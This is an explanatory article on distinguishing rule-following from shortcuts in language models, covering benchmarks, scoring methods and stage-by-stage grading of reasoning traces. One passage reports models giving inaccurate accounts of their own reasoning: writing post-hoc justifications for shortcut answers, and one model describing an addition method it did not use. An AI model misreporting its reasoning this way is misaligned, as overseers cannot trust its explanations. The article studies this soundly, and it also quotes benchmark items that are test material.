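# Telling rule-based reasoning from shortcuts in language-model answers

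## What is the difference between following a rule and taking a shortcut?

A language model is a program that continues a text piece by piece, having learned from a very large body of writing which continuations are likely. Researchers mostly judge such models by asking questions with known answers and counting the correct replies. This count doesn't show how a model reached its answers. The model may have worked out how the parts of a question fit together and applied the rule that governs them, or it may have relied on familiar words and background expectations that pointed to the same answer.

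A model asked "What did the cat do?" about the sentence "The cat that the dog chased meowed" can use grammar to reach the right answer, "meowed". The clause "that the dog chased" sits inside the main clause and describes "cat", so removing it leaves "The cat meowed". The model can also rely on the association between "cat" and "meowed", which holds whatever words separate them, because cats meow and dogs do not. Or it can habitually pair the first noun of a sentence with the last verb, which requires no knowledge of clauses or cats.

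*The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (Madhusudan, Chen and Emami, 2025) pairs it with a sentence that has the same grammar but less helpful words: "The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail." The correct answer to "What did the waiter do?" is that the waiter delivered mail. Association now points to the wrong noun, since mailmen deliver mail and waiters seat people. Parsing the sentence still gives the right answer, but so does the habit of matching the first noun, "waiter," with the last phrase, "delivered mail." A model that answers correctly here did not rely on association alone, but it may still have ignored the grammar.

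Changing the word order rules out that explanation. *Tracing the complexity profiles of different linguistic phenomena through the intrinsic dimension* (2026), a study of models' internal representations, used 50,000 matched sentences in which the same words appear once with the clause in the middle and once with it at the end. Reordering the waiter sentence in this way gives "The mailman seated the waiter that delivered mail." If the question is what the mailman did, both association and the habit of position lead to "delivered mail", while the grammar leads to "seated the waiter". However, a habit of pairing each noun with the next verb would also give the right answer. The table adds that habit and a reordered cat sentence.

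| Sentence and question | Right answer | Association | First noun, last verb | Noun, next verb |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The cat that the dog chased meowed. What did the cat do? | meowed | right | right | wrong (chased) |
| The waiter that the mailman seated delivered mail. What did the waiter do? | delivered mail | wrong (seated someone) | right | wrong (seated) |
| The dog chased the cat that meowed. What did the dog do? | chased the cat | right | wrong (meowed) | right |
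| The mailman seated the waiter that delivered mail. What did the mailman do? | seated the waiter | wrong (delivered mail) | wrong (delivered mail) | right |

Each shortcut gets two of the four rows right. Only parsing gets them all.

### Terms

The *structure* of an input is the set of relations in it that determine the right answer, such as which noun goes with which verb or, in a word problem, which quantity depends on which. To *parse* an input is to recover its structure, and the result is also called a parse. *Interpretation* is the stage that gives the parsed input a meaning, including who did what, what the question asks, and which rule applies. A model could parse the cat sentence perfectly and still answer "ran from the dog" because it misinterpreted the question.

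A *lexical cue* is a word or word pairing that suggests an answer regardless of structure, as "cat" suggests "meowed". A *prior* is an expectation, learned in training, about what is usually true or usually the answer. The two often favor the same answer. In *Do Large Language Models Perform Latent Multi-Hop Reasoning without Exploiting Shortcuts?*, Yang, Kassner and colleagues have models name the country that hosted the Summer Olympics in the year Scarlett Johansson was born. The model is meant to get from her birth year, 1984, to the host city, Los Angeles, and then to the United States. But her name and "United States" may have appeared close together in the training text, which makes her name a cue. The United States is also a common answer to questions about countries, so the prior favors it too. Yang and colleagues therefore excluded questions whose subject and answer might have appeared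 together in training.

A *shortcut* is a way to reach the answer that skips the structure or rule the item is meant to test and works only on some items. Many shortcuts rely on cues or priors, but the habit of position relies on neither. Shortcuts also occur well outside grammar. The survey *Opening the Black Box* (2026) describes models that do arithmetic as if the order of the numbers never mattered, which is harmless for addition but wrong for subtraction. *Rule-based reasoning* reaches the answer by a procedure that uses the relevant structure, so it keeps working when words and expectations change.

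The usual way of scoring answers is *exact match*, which gives credit only if the final answer equals a reference answer, usually after light clean-up of the text. The answer "meowed" therefore gets the same credit whether the model reached it by following a rule or by taking a shortcut.

### Why one correct answer cannot settle it

Any single answer fits a great many rules. Yamada (2010), in *Rule Following*, makes this point about actions in general. Whatever an agent does conforms to every rule of the form "do this if C", where C is any condition true at the time, and there are infinitely many such conditions. Following a rule therefore has to mean more than conforming to it. According to PhilPapers' *rule following* entry, which starts from Wittgenstein, a rule is something that actions can agree or conflict with, and grasping it can help to produce and explain an action.

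To say that a model follows a rule is to say how it would behave on inputs nobody has tried yet. If the rule depends on grammar, the model's answer should still follow the grammar when the nouns are swapped, and should change when the same nouns are put in different grammatical roles. One correct answer is far too little evidence of this, and a thousand are hardly better if the shortcut would have produced the same answers.

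Let *R*(*x*) be the answer the rule gives on item *x*, and *S*(*x*) the answer the shortcut gives. A model that uses only the shortcut will score exactly the share of test items on which *S*(*x*) = *R*(*x*). If that share is 90%, the model scores 90% without ever applying the rule, and only the remaining 10% of items can help show which of the two it uses.

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a network to tell pictures of stars from pictures of moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left, and the moons were in the other two corners. The network did very well on new pictures with the same arrangement, but when the researchers moved the shapes around, it did no better than random guessing because it had learned their positions. On the original pictures, it could also have succeeded by using shape, or by counting white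 pixels, since the moons were smaller. Scores on pictures with that arrangement could not distinguish the three strategies. Geirhos and colleagues define shortcuts as strategies that do well on test data drawn in the same way as the training data but badly on data that differ systematically.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Rule-Following and Intentionality* (2022) centers on Saul Kripke's reading of Wittgenstein, which challenges the idea that there are any facts about what words mean. Researchers can test a model without resolving that challenge. They need to name an alternative explanation to the rule and find inputs for which the two predict different answers. Their conclusions then apply only to the alternatives they thought to name.

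### A matter of degree

The distinction is less clear in actual models, because the same model may follow a rule on some problems and take a shortcut on others. It may parse a sentence with one embedded clause but guess from plausibility when there are six, which is roughly the pattern Madhusudan and colleagues report. *How Does Unfaithful Reasoning Emerge from Autoregressive Training?* (2026) shows a similar dependence on the input in a controlled experiment, using models trained on arithmetic that wraps around at 38, with the intermediate steps written out. When one of the numbers in the problem was 0, 2 or 19, the answer was very likely to be zero whatever the middle step gave, and the models relied more on skipping that step.

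A model can also follow rules and take shortcuts at the same time. In *Incremental Sentence Processing Mechanisms in Autoregressive Transformer Language Models*, Hanna and Mueller (2024) examined how two small models processed openings such as "After the politician signed the bill". If a comma comes next, the bill is what the politician signed; if "was" comes next, the bill starts a new clause. Hanna and Mueller broke the models' internal activity into components and estimated how much switching each one off would shift the balance between the two continuations. Many of the influential components tracked syntax, such as the ends of subordinate clauses or nouns serving as objects. Others reflected heuristics unrelated to the syntax, and components favoring opposite readings were active together. The isolated components did not reproduce the smaller model's full behavior, so the study is poor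 evidence of how much the models rely on syntax or heuristics, though it is good evidence that they use both.

It is usually better to ask on which inputs the structure determines the model's answer, and how strongly, because asking only whether the model parses is too coarse.

### Where the worry came from

The worry about shortcuts took its present form in work on *natural language inference*, where a program receives two sentences, a premise and a hypothesis, and must determine whether the premise entails the hypothesis, contradicts it, or does neither. For a large dataset called SNLI, crowd workers read a premise and wrote one hypothesis of each kind. In *Annotation Artifacts in Natural Language Inference Data*, Gururangan, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2018) trained a simple text classifier on the hypotheses alone. It labeled 67% of the test items correctly, against 34% for always choosing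 the most common label, even though it could not have judged entailment without the premise.

The workers' word choices hinted at the labels. They tended to use "nobody" or "no" in contradictions and general words such as "animal" or "outdoors" in entailments. Even "cat" was a sign of contradiction, probably because so many premises described photographs of dogs. In *Hypothesis Only Baselines in Natural Language Inference*, Poliak, Naradowsky and colleagues (2018) ran the same kind of check on ten datasets. Their hypothesis-only model did better than always guessing the most common label on six of them. On one, it also beat the best published result from systems that used both sentences.

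A test of this kind proves that a shortcut is available, but not that a full model uses it. Gururangan and colleagues partly addressed this by splitting the test items according to whether the hypothesis-only classifier had got them right. The best of three strong models scored 93.4% on the items the classifier got right and 72.7% on the rest. The cues clearly helped, but 72.7% is still far above guessing, so the model was also using something else.

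McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen (2019), in *Right for the Wrong Reasons*, tested the models more directly. Their dataset, HANS, targets three heuristics that a model might use in place of syntax:

- *Lexical overlap*: the premise entails any sentence built from its words. It fails on "The doctor was paid by the actor", which does not entail "The doctor paid the actor".
- *Subsequence*: the premise entails any unbroken stretch of itself. It fails on "The doctor near the actor danced", which does not entail "The actor danced".
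- *Constituent*: the premise entails any complete phrase in its parse. It fails on "If the artist slept, the actor ran", which does not entail "The artist slept".

For each heuristic, HANS has 5,000 items on which the heuristic gives the right label and 5,000 on which it gives the wrong one. McCoy and colleagues tested four models that had learned the task from another dataset, MultiNLI, and scored well on its ordinary test. The models were almost always right when a heuristic gave the right label. When it gave the wrong one, most accuracies were under 10%, although guessing would score 50%. BERT, the strongest of the four, scored about 84% on MultiNLI and 0% on HANS items that merely swapped subject and object. Crowd workers averaged 76%, so the sentences were somewhat hard for people too. But they did about equally well on both kinds of item, so their errors did not follow the pattern the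 heuristics predict.

Much of the problem came from the training data. MultiNLI contained 2,158 training examples that supported the overlap heuristic and 261 that contradicted it, so the heuristic gave the right label for 89% of these examples. When McCoy and colleagues added 30,000 HANS-like examples to the training set, most of the failures went away. But some of the fixes taught the model new shortcuts. In one run, the added examples included many passive premises that did not entail their hypotheses and none that did, and BERT then scored 0% on passive premises that did entail theirs.

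*UNMASK* (2026) reproduces the old result, with a standard BERT scoring 84.6% on MultiNLI but 9.5% on the HANS items where word overlap misleads. Larger models behave differently. *Using DeepSpeed and Megatron to Train Megatron-Turing NLG 530B* (2022) reports that a 530-billion-parameter model scored 51.6% on HANS with no worked examples in the prompt and 73.2% with the most examples tried. *Lost in Inference* (Madaan, Esiobu and colleagues, 2024) found the same jump in six later models, much of it from a single example. A score near 50% with no examples may therefore mean that the model had not identified the task, rather than that it relied on word overlap. *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models* (2026) offers weak evidence that some models underuse their syntactic mechanisms. Amplifying the parts of a one-billion-parameter model that track a certain kind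 of long-distance dependency raised its HANS accuracy from 52.3% to 54.9%, but the gain is small and both scores are close to chance.

### What changed when models began to write out their reasoning

The classifiers of 2018 and 2019 returned only a label, so researchers had to infer how a model reached its answers from the pattern of right and wrong labels over many items. Current models often write a *reasoning trace*, step-by-step text that comes before the final answer. A grader can divide a trace into stages, such as parse, interpretation, rule application and answer, and mark each one right or wrong with a *stage label*. Suppose a model writes that the first noun goes with the last verb, so the waiter delivered mail. Exact-match scoring gives full credit because the final answer is right, but a grader who reads the trace also marks the parse wrong.

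Writing out the steps can also change whether a model follows a rule or takes a shortcut. In *Knowing the Facts but Choosing the Shortcut*, Lehmann, Lee and colleagues (2026) studied how models compare two entities on a numerical property. They found that prompting for step-by-step reasoning made models of every size they tested rely more on the relevant numbers.

A trace is text that the model produced, and it may not show how the model reached its answer. *When Confidence Rises Too Early* (2026) describes models that settle on an answer by a shortcut and then write a coherent justification for it. Their confidence in the final answer is often high near the start of the trace, before the steps that supposedly lead to it. *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (2026) recounts how researchers looked inside Claude 3.5 Haiku as it added 36 and 59 and saw it combine a calculation with something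 like a memorized table of sums. When asked how it got the answer, the model described adding digit by digit and carrying the one, which is a valid way to add but not the method it had used.

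## What does an exact-match score hide?

Bean, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring what Matters*, reviewed 445 benchmarks, the standard test sets for language models, and found that 81.3% used exact match for at least part of the score and 40.7% used nothing else. Exact match is easy to compute and gives the same result every time, but it gives credit for right answers that a model reached by a faulty method and rejects right answers written in an unexpected form.

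### From text to score

A scoring program first has to find the answer in the model's text. It then cleans the answer up, for example by ignoring capital letters or removing the comma from "1,200", and compares the result with the reference answer.

The scoring program usually finds the answer by searching for a fixed pattern of words. The code for MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test with up to ten options per question, searches for "answer is" followed by a letter from A to J. *ABCD* (2026) reports that a similar pattern worked on over 95% of responses from most models but only 70 to 80% of those from two DeepSeek models, mainly because of formatting slips such as missing spaces. When a response contained no answer, the study's program picked one at random, so even an empty response could earn a point.

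Clean-up can also change an answer. *Mind the Gap... or Not?* (2025) describes a program that scores math answers in several languages. The program deletes every comma and treats every period as a decimal point. In French, "3,5" means three and a half, but the program reads it as 35. In German, "2.000" means two thousand, but the program reads it as 2.

Qwen3-8B, a small open model, answered 1,319 grade-school word problems once, and Verma (2026), in *Inference for Reasoning Models*, scored the saved responses in three ways. Taking the last number in each response gave an accuracy of 90.4%, and taking the number after a required marker gave 87.9%. Searching for phrases such as "answer is" or for a closing equals sign gave only 54.6%, because this search often picked up a number from the middle of the working. Since the responses were the same, the 36-point gap between the highest and lowest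 scores came entirely from the scoring method.

### How much a correct answer proves

Some credit on a multiple-choice test comes from luck, and a standard correction estimates how much. Suppose a model knows the answers to a share *p* of the questions and guesses on the rest, and each guess succeeds with probability *g*. Its observed accuracy is then

*p* + (1 − *p*)*g*

which rearranges to *p* = (observed accuracy − *g*) / (1 − *g*). With four options, *g* is 25%. A model that scores 70% therefore knows (0.70 − 0.25) / 0.75 = 60% of the answers, and one in seven of its correct answers was a lucky guess.

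*AusClinBench* (Epstein, 2026), a test of models on Australian clinical rules, corrects for guessing question by question because some questions are easier to guess than others. The correction lowers the weakest model's score from 51.5% to 45.6%. The top model's score stays at 92.7% because its few errors were on questions with almost no chance of a lucky guess.

The correction assumes that a model without the answer picks at random from all the options. If the model can rule out some options, the true *g* is higher and the true *p* is lower. The correction also removes only lucky guesses, so it still counts a shortcut that reliably gives the right answer as knowledge.

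Estimating whether a model used a rule or a shortcut takes Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in light of evidence. The numbers in this example are invented. Suppose that a model uses either the rule or a shortcut, that the two are equally likely beforehand, and that the rule gives the right answer 95% of the time. On items like the cat sentence, where association points to the right answer, suppose the shortcut succeeds 90% of the time. After one correct answer, the probability that the model used the rule is

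(0.5 × 0.95) / (0.5 × 0.95 + 0.5 × 0.90) ≈ 51%

We have learned almost nothing from the answer. Suppose the shortcut succeeds only 10% of the time on items like the waiter sentence, where association leads to the wrong answer. The same calculation then gives about 90%.

| Item (invented numbers) | Shortcut succeeds | Probability of the rule after a right answer | After a wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
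| Like the cat sentence | 90% | 51% | 33% |
| Like the waiter sentence | 10% | 90% | 5% |

More correct answers strengthen the evidence that the model is using the rule, but only slowly if the shortcut would usually get the items right too. If the model uses the same route throughout and its errors are independent, ten correct answers in a row on cat-like items raise the probability that it is using the rule to only 63%, while two on waiter-like items raise it to 99%.

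### Credit for answers reached by a bad route

Researchers can estimate how well a shortcut would score on a multiple-choice test by hiding the question and showing only the options. The hypothesis-only test in natural language inference uses the same idea. In *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) trained a small language model to pick the right option without the question. It scored 39% on new items from MMLU, a 57-subject test where chance is 25%, and 83% on new items from the second version of TruthfulQA, where chance is 50%.

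The small model trained to guess from the options scored 41% on MMLU-Pro, where chance is only 10%. GPT-4 Turbo wrote extra wrong options for that test, which made lucky guesses rarer but seem to have made the right option easier to pick out. If a model scores 70% on MMLU-Pro and guesses blindly when it doesn't know, the guessing correction gives a *p* of 67%. If it can guess from the options as well as the trained model did, *p* is 49%. That figure is probably too low, because the same small model scored only 23% before this training, which would put *p* at 61%.

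Removing the cues is difficult. GoldenSwag is a cleaned-up subset of HellaSwag, a commonsense test. When shown only the answer options, untrained models score lower on GoldenSwag than on HellaSwag, but the model that Chandak and colleagues trained scored higher, with 93% on GoldenSwag and 87% on HellaSwag.

Balepur, Desai and Rudinger (2025), in *Test-Time Reasoners Are Strategic Multiple-Choice Test-Takers*, gave 12 more capable models, with no special training, only the answer options and not the question. They used 1,000 questions from each of three tests: ARC (grade-school science), MMLU, and the graduate-level SuperGPQA. All the models scored well above chance, and GPT-5 reached 55.7% on ARC, where chance is about 25%. Writing out their reasoning first improved the models' scores in 25 of 36 combinations of model and test when they could see the question, but in only 15 when they could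 not.

The researchers then read 180 of these traces from ARC to see how the models had chosen. Some used shallow cues, such as picking 1.5 because it was the "messiest" number. In one case, the hidden question asked which object would best demonstrate a reaction that gives off heat. Gemini 2.5 Pro saw only the options, which were a car engine, a refrigerator, a frying pan and a glass bottle, and picked the engine because it was the only one not found in a kitchen. When the researchers replaced the engine with a gas stove, which is also a right answer, the model picked the glass bottle.

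In many traces, the models used better methods than shallow cues, such as recalling relevant facts, ruling out options that were false in themselves, or inferring the missing question and answering it. When a model tried to infer the question, its guess matched the real question's meaning 83% of the time if it chose the right answer and 9% of the time if it chose a wrong one. Using shallow cues roughly halved the odds of a right answer on ARC but had no clear effect on MMLU. Balepur and colleagues conclude that answering correctly without the question does not always indicate a flaw in the model or the test.

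That conclusion is reasonable, but it relies on the traces reflecting how the models chose. The researchers checked this in several ways. For instance, they altered the options in 42 questions, and the models always either changed their answer or mentioned the alteration. They still treat the traces as "soft evidence", and they could not rule out that the models had seen some of the questions in training. Inferring a hidden question is a different skill from answering a visible one, so even a clever choices-only answer is weak evidence that the model knows the subject.

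Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026), in *BenchMarker*, built this distinction into a tool for checking tests. It flags a question as having a shortcut only if models can answer it from the options alone and the question they infer does not match the real one. For example, the options might be styrofoam plates, motor oil, medicine and a soda can. The tool would flag the question if a model picked the can because it is the only drink, but not if the model noticed that the other three don't break down and correctly inferred that the question is about recycling.

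Models may still use the question when they can see it. On ARC and MMLU, they did far better with the question than without it, so the options alone cannot explain their scores. On SuperGPQA, three models that answered without reasoning did about equally well with or without the question, so the options could explain most of their scores.

Giving a model the same problems with and without answer options provides more direct evidence. Chandak and colleagues did this with a 7-billion-parameter model and the hardest problems in MATH, a set of competition mathematics questions. The model scored much higher on the multiple-choice version. In 85% of the cases where the results differed between formats, the model picked the right option but could not produce the right answer itself.

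### No credit for right answers

AusClinBench shows the opposite error. Its scoring program requires every part of an answer to match the reference exactly. Epstein asked each model every question twice, once alone and once with the text of the relevant rule, and counted a "reasoning failure" when the model got both wrong. An early version had 168 such failures among 3,042 model-question pairs. Epstein read the answers and found that many were right. Models had written "the entire limb" where the reference was "entire_limb", or "only if clinically necessary" where it was "clinically necessary". One reference contained a hyphen where the models had used a slightly longer dash.

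Epstein then gave nine of these questions a fixed list of possible answers and ran every model on them again. Reasoning failures on the nine fell from 107 to 16. Part of that drop may have occurred because recognizing an answer is easier than producing one. But the list did not make every question trivial. One question included a rule that applied "unless there are exceptional circumstances", and 13 of 28 models still chose "no exception applies".

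The problem appears in other tests too. In *BERT-as-a-Judge*, Gisserot-Boukhlef, Boizard and colleagues (2026) ran 36 models on 15 tasks and told them to end with "Final answer:" and the answer. They compared pattern-based scoring with the verdicts of a language model that was given the question and the reference answer. Those verdicts agreed with human graders 97.5% of the time. Llama-3 70B, the largest Llama model tested, broke the format on more than 60% of math problems with free-form answers. The scoring program underestimated it by 30 points, mostly because of these format errors, and it fell 13 places in the ranking. On multiple-choice tasks, Qwen-3 32B almost always followed the format but still lost 24 points and fell about 18 places. Nearly all of that loss occurred because the program extracted its answers but failed to match them to the reference answers. A ranking by exact match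 can therefore partly reflect how models present their answers.

A zero may also mean that the model never reached an answer. In Verma's experiment, Qwen3-8B scored 93.2% with a limit of 1,024 tokens (words or pieces of words) per response but 51.6% with a limit of 256, because most responses were cut off. Yang and Hou (2026), in *Accuracy Hides How Language Models Fail*, set a limit of 2,048 tokens on MATH problems. Three Qwen models hit it without giving a final answer in 49 of 450 responses, and two DeepSeek models did so in 5 of 300. The scoring program put DeepSeek 7.9 points behind Qwen. After three language models rechecked some of the rejected answers, DeepSeek was 6.9 points ahead. But the recheck covered 93% of DeepSeek's rejected responses and only 31% of Qwen's, so it doesn't settle which did better.

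Marking right answers wrong also distorts the evidence about whether a model used the rule or a shortcut. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a scoring program rejects one in five right answers, regardless of how the model reached them. If the model scored zero on the waiter-like item in the table, the probability that it used the rule would then be 21%, up from 5% without those errors.

A wrong reference answer can cause correct answers to be marked wrong and incorrect ones to be marked right. One AusClinBench question asked how long a teenager should receive preventive treatment after acute rheumatic fever. Its reference answer came from a 2017 review, but the Australian guideline had changed in 2020. Nineteen of the 28 models gave the current answer and were marked wrong, while eight gave the outdated answer and were marked right. Epstein later corrected the reference and rescored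 the answers.

### Looser matching

Comparing answers less literally can give credit to correct answers that an exact match rejects. Simple clean-up that ignores capitals, underscores, dashes and leading articles would have marked 25 of the 107 reasoning failures in AusClinBench as correct, but most of the others were paraphrases.

Comparing what answers mean or do works better than exact matching. In *Less Is More*, Narasimhan (2026) had a model write search queries for analyzing code. Only 26.7% of the queries matched the reference text exactly, but 43.3% returned the same results as the reference when run. Chandak and colleagues had a second language model decide whether an answer meant the same as the reference. On MATH, even a very small model judged this almost perfectly.

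None of these methods removes undeserved credit. A looser comparison that accepts everything the strict one accepted can add points but not remove them. An answer produced by pairing the first noun with the last verb still gets a point on the waiter sentence, whether the comparison is strict or loose.

Looser matching can add undeserved credit, because two queries may return the same results on one program and different results on another. Scores that include partial credit can also overrate weak systems. *The IOL-AI Challenge* (Sánchez, Berrada and colleagues, 2026) found that automatic scores at the 2026 International Linguistics Olympiad ranked systems in the same order as the human jury but gave weak ones about 13 points more than the jury did.

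Removing undeserved credit requires better test items or a grader who looks at more than the answer. For example, the "derivation-adjusted accuracy" in *Right Answer, Wrong Method* (2026) counts a correct answer only if the model's written solution did not use a shortcut.

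## How is each stage of a reasoning trace marked right or wrong?

An exact-match program needs only the right answer. A grader that marks a trace stage by stage also needs a *gold derivation*, a reference solution that gives the correct result of every stage. The grader can be a person, a program or a *judge model*, which is a language model that grades another model's work. In each case the procedure has five steps.

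1. Choose the stages. A question about a sentence has four: parse, interpretation, rule application and answer. Other tasks need other stages. For picture puzzles, He, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *StemBind*, use encoding the picture, inferring the rule, mapping the rule onto the answer options, and choosing an option.
2. Write the gold derivation, with one result per stage. He and colleagues had language models draft theirs, two people review every item, and an expert settle disagreements.
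3. Split the trace into pieces that each do one job. The sentence "Therefore, x should be 17, but I should double-check" does two, so Lee, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *ReasoningFlow*, would cut it in half. The instructions in *Cognitive Profiling of LRMs' Reasoning Traces Using Bloom's Taxonomy* (2026) also forbid the annotator to reword the text or add anything it leaves out.
4. Match each piece to a stage. A long trace may return to the same stage several times or skip one.
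5. Compare each stage with the gold derivation and label it right or wrong.

### A worked example

The sentence "The cat that the dog that the boy saw chased meowed" has one clause inside another. The boy saw the dog, the dog chased the cat, and the cat meowed. If the question is what the entity the boy saw did, the right answer is "chased the cat". Here are three invented traces:

- Trace A: "The boy saw the dog, the dog chased the cat, and the cat meowed. So the question is about the dog. The dog chased the cat."
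- Trace B: "The boy saw the dog, the cat chased the dog, and the dog meowed. So the question is about the dog. Dogs chase cats, so it chased the cat."
- Trace C: "The boy saw the dog, the cat chased the dog, and the dog meowed. So the question is about the dog. The dog meowed."

Comparing each stage with the gold derivation gives these labels:

| Stage | Gold derivation | Trace A | Trace B | Trace C |
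|---|---|---|---|---|
| Parse | The boy saw the dog, the dog chased the cat, the cat meowed | right | wrong | wrong |
| Interpretation | The question asks what the dog did | right | right | right |
| Rule application | "Chased" is the verb whose subject is the dog, and its object is the cat | right | right | wrong |
| Answer | chased the cat | right | right | wrong |

Traces A and B differ only in the parse label. In trace B, the model attached two of the three verbs to the wrong nouns and then relied on what dogs usually do.

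### Counting the labels

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a grader has marked 100 traces on sentences like this one.

| | Parse right | Parse wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer right | 49 | 21 | 70 |
| Answer wrong | 12 | 18 | 30 |
| Total | 61 | 39 | 100 |

Three proportions follow, where the upright bar means "given that":

P(parse right | answer right) = 49/70 = 70%

P(answer right | parse right) = 49/61 ≈ 80%

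P(answer right | parse wrong) = 21/39 ≈ 54%

The first figure means that 30% of the right answers came with a wrong parse. The share with a right parse, 70%, is only a little higher than the 61% among all the traces, so a right answer is weak evidence of a right parse. The second figure means that the model still failed in a fifth of the cases where it had parsed the sentence correctly, so some of its errors come from a later stage.

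The third figure, 21 right answers in 39 traces, is the sign of a shortcut only because it is well above chance. The sentence has three verbs, so a model that picked one at random would be right a third of the time, or in about 13 traces. A model that read its answer off a random wrong parse would be right 20% of the time, because there are six ways to match three nouns with three verbs, and only one of the five wrong ways still makes the dog the one that chased. Picking verbs at random would produce 21 or more right answers less than one time in a hundred. Something other than the written parse led the model to the right answer, and the expectation that dogs chase cats is an obvious candidate.

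Background expectations may not be needed to explain the 54%, because wrong parses are not random. One natural mistake is to match nouns and verbs in order of appearance, so that the cat saw, the dog chased and the boy meowed. This parse is wrong but still gives the dog the right verb. If most of the 39 wrong parses were of this kind, they would explain the 54% on their own. A grader should therefore record which verb was matched to which noun, not just that the parse was wrong.

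### Asking about each stage separately

Researchers can also test each stage with its own question. Cryptic crosswords suit this well because every clue combines a definition of the answer with wordplay that describes how to build it from letters. One clue in Sadallah, Kotova and Kochmar (2024), *What Makes Cryptic Crosswords Challenging for LLMs?*, has the definition "language model" and wordplay that calls for the letter L followed by an anagram of "Alma", which gives "LLaMA".

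Sadallah and colleagues asked three models of the time to pick out the definition in cryptic crossword clues, name the type of wordplay and solve the clues. The models found the definition in 19% to 41% of clues and named the wordplay in 20% to 45%, but they solved only 2% to 16%. When the researchers supplied the answer and asked for an explanation, ChatGPT wrongly explained one answer, "parmesan", as a rearrangement of "pan" with "to cook cheese" added.

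Separate scores like these show which stages are hard, but not whether a model had found the definition in the clues it solved. Supplying the definition gives a little evidence on this, since it raised ChatGPT's accuracy only from 13.4% to 16.2%. Finding the definition was therefore probably not the main obstacle.

He et al. solved this problem by asking every question about the same picture. For each of 2,298 puzzles, a model had to answer several questions about what the picture showed, one about the rule behind it, and one about which option completed it. When the eleven models tested, from two families, answered all the other questions correctly, they chose the right option only 48.8% of the time. This figure corresponds to the 80% in the invented table. An ordinary score would not have distinguished the failures that remained, after correct answers about the picture and the rule, from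 errors in describing the picture.

The researchers also had a judge model mark the written traces of seven models. On average, it marked the encoding right in 43.5% of traces, the rule in 42.2%, the mapping in 30.5% and the final stage in 45.9%. Since the final stage was right more often than the mapping before it, at least 15% of the traces had a wrong mapping but a right final stage, as in trace B. Some of those final answers were surely lucky guesses among the options.

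He and colleagues then checked the stage labels by giving the models the correct result of each stage in turn. The correct mapping produced the largest gain, 10.9 points on average, which supports the finding that mapping was the weak stage. But the mapping is also close to the answer, so some of the gain would be expected even if the models had no special trouble with it.

### Choices that change the labels

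The table labels each stage of traces A, B and C by comparing it with the gold derivation. Each stage could instead be compared with the earlier conclusions in the same trace. The rule application in trace C would then be right, because the model correctly took the dog's verb from a parse that was already wrong. The rule application in trace B would be wrong, because the model had just written that the dog meowed.

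For finding shortcuts, the second standard is more useful at the middle stages. It marks trace B wrong at the stage where the model dropped its own parse and turned to background knowledge, and it counts the one mistake in trace C only once. The parse and the answer still have to be compared with the gold derivation, since a model's own conclusions cannot show that its first step was right. To handle repeated errors, He and colleagues instead go through the stages in order and attribute the failure to the first wrong one. About a quarter of their traces had inconsistent stage labels, so they treat those counts as secondary evidence.

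An early system used both standards at once. Saparov and He (2022), in *Language Models Are Greedy Reasoners*, created a dataset called PrOntoQA, in which a program generates statements such as "Each cat is a carnivore" and "Every carnivore is not herbivorous", adds that Fae is a cat, and asks whether it is true that Fae is not herbivorous. The sentences are so regular that the program can also turn each sentence of a model's trace back into a logical formula. It then checks three properties of the step:

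- *Validity*: the step follows from earlier ones.
- *Atomicity*: the step takes a single application of a rule, with nothing skipped.
- *Utility*: the step stays on the route of the gold proof. "Fae is a mammal" may be perfectly valid, but it doesn't help to prove anything about what Fae eats.

Using these labels, Saparov and He found that the best model they tested, a version of GPT-3, rarely made invalid steps. Its failed proofs most often first went wrong at a valid step that led away from the goal, which a single right-or-wrong mark per step would not have shown.

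**Errors that the model later corrects.** Suppose a model first writes that the boy chased the dog, then notices the mistake and writes the correct parse. The parse counts as wrong if the grader marks the first attempt and right if the grader marks the last. The choice of which attempt to mark matters for current models. Lee and colleagues analyzed 1,260 traces as graphs in which each step is linked to the earlier steps it builds on. Reasoning models stopped to check a step midway about 19 times per trace, and most of their erroneous steps played no part in deriving the final answer. To find out what supported the answer, the grader should mark the version that the answer builds on and record the corrected error separately. Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), who check claims about grid puzzles against a working copy of the puzzle, also have a separate category for claims that a model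 made only tentatively.

A model may skip a stage, for example by writing "The dog chased the cat" without any parse. *Reasoning Depth and Environment Complexity* (2026) describes a program that marks process and answer separately, and counts the process as wrong if the written solution is missing or the program cannot read it. That rule is easy to apply, but it can make the model appear to have used a shortcut. Suppose 10 of the 39 traces with a "wrong" parse had no written parse, and 8 of those 10 had the right answer. Excluding them lowers P(answer right | parse wrong) from 54% to 13/29, or 45%, and picking at random among the three verbs would do at least that well more than one time in ten. Labelling missing parses "not stated" instead of "wrong" avoids the problem.

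A skipped step can be a clue that the model drew on background knowledge. In PrOntoQA, the model did much better when the statements were true of the real world than when they were about invented creatures, and its accuracy on the true statements did not drop as the proofs grew from three steps to five. Saparov and He attribute both results to background knowledge that let the model skip steps.

**Valid routes that differ from the gold proof.** Saparov and He scored whole proofs in four ways. The strictest allowed only steps like those in the gold proof, and the most permissive also accepted skipped steps and steps that used an additional valid rule. Over 48 experiments, the share of right answers tracked the most permissive score best and the strictest one poorly. They concluded that answer accuracy is a suitable measure of reasoning on this task. The support for this is weaker than it seems,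 because they compared averages for whole experiments, which can rise and fall together even if some of the right answers come with bad proofs. They also counted a proof as correct if it contained an acceptable path from the premises to the conclusion, even if other steps in the trace were invalid.

### Marking by program

A program gives the same label every time and can mark thousands of traces, but it is difficult to give it something it can check. *ENGTRACE* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) uses 150 engineering templates, each a short program that generates a problem and calculates every quantity in its solution. The intermediate quantities not given in the problem are called *milestones*. The marking program searches a model's response for each milestone and accepts any number within 0.5% of it, in any unit and anywhere in the text. A judge model then assesses the milestones that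 the search did not find.

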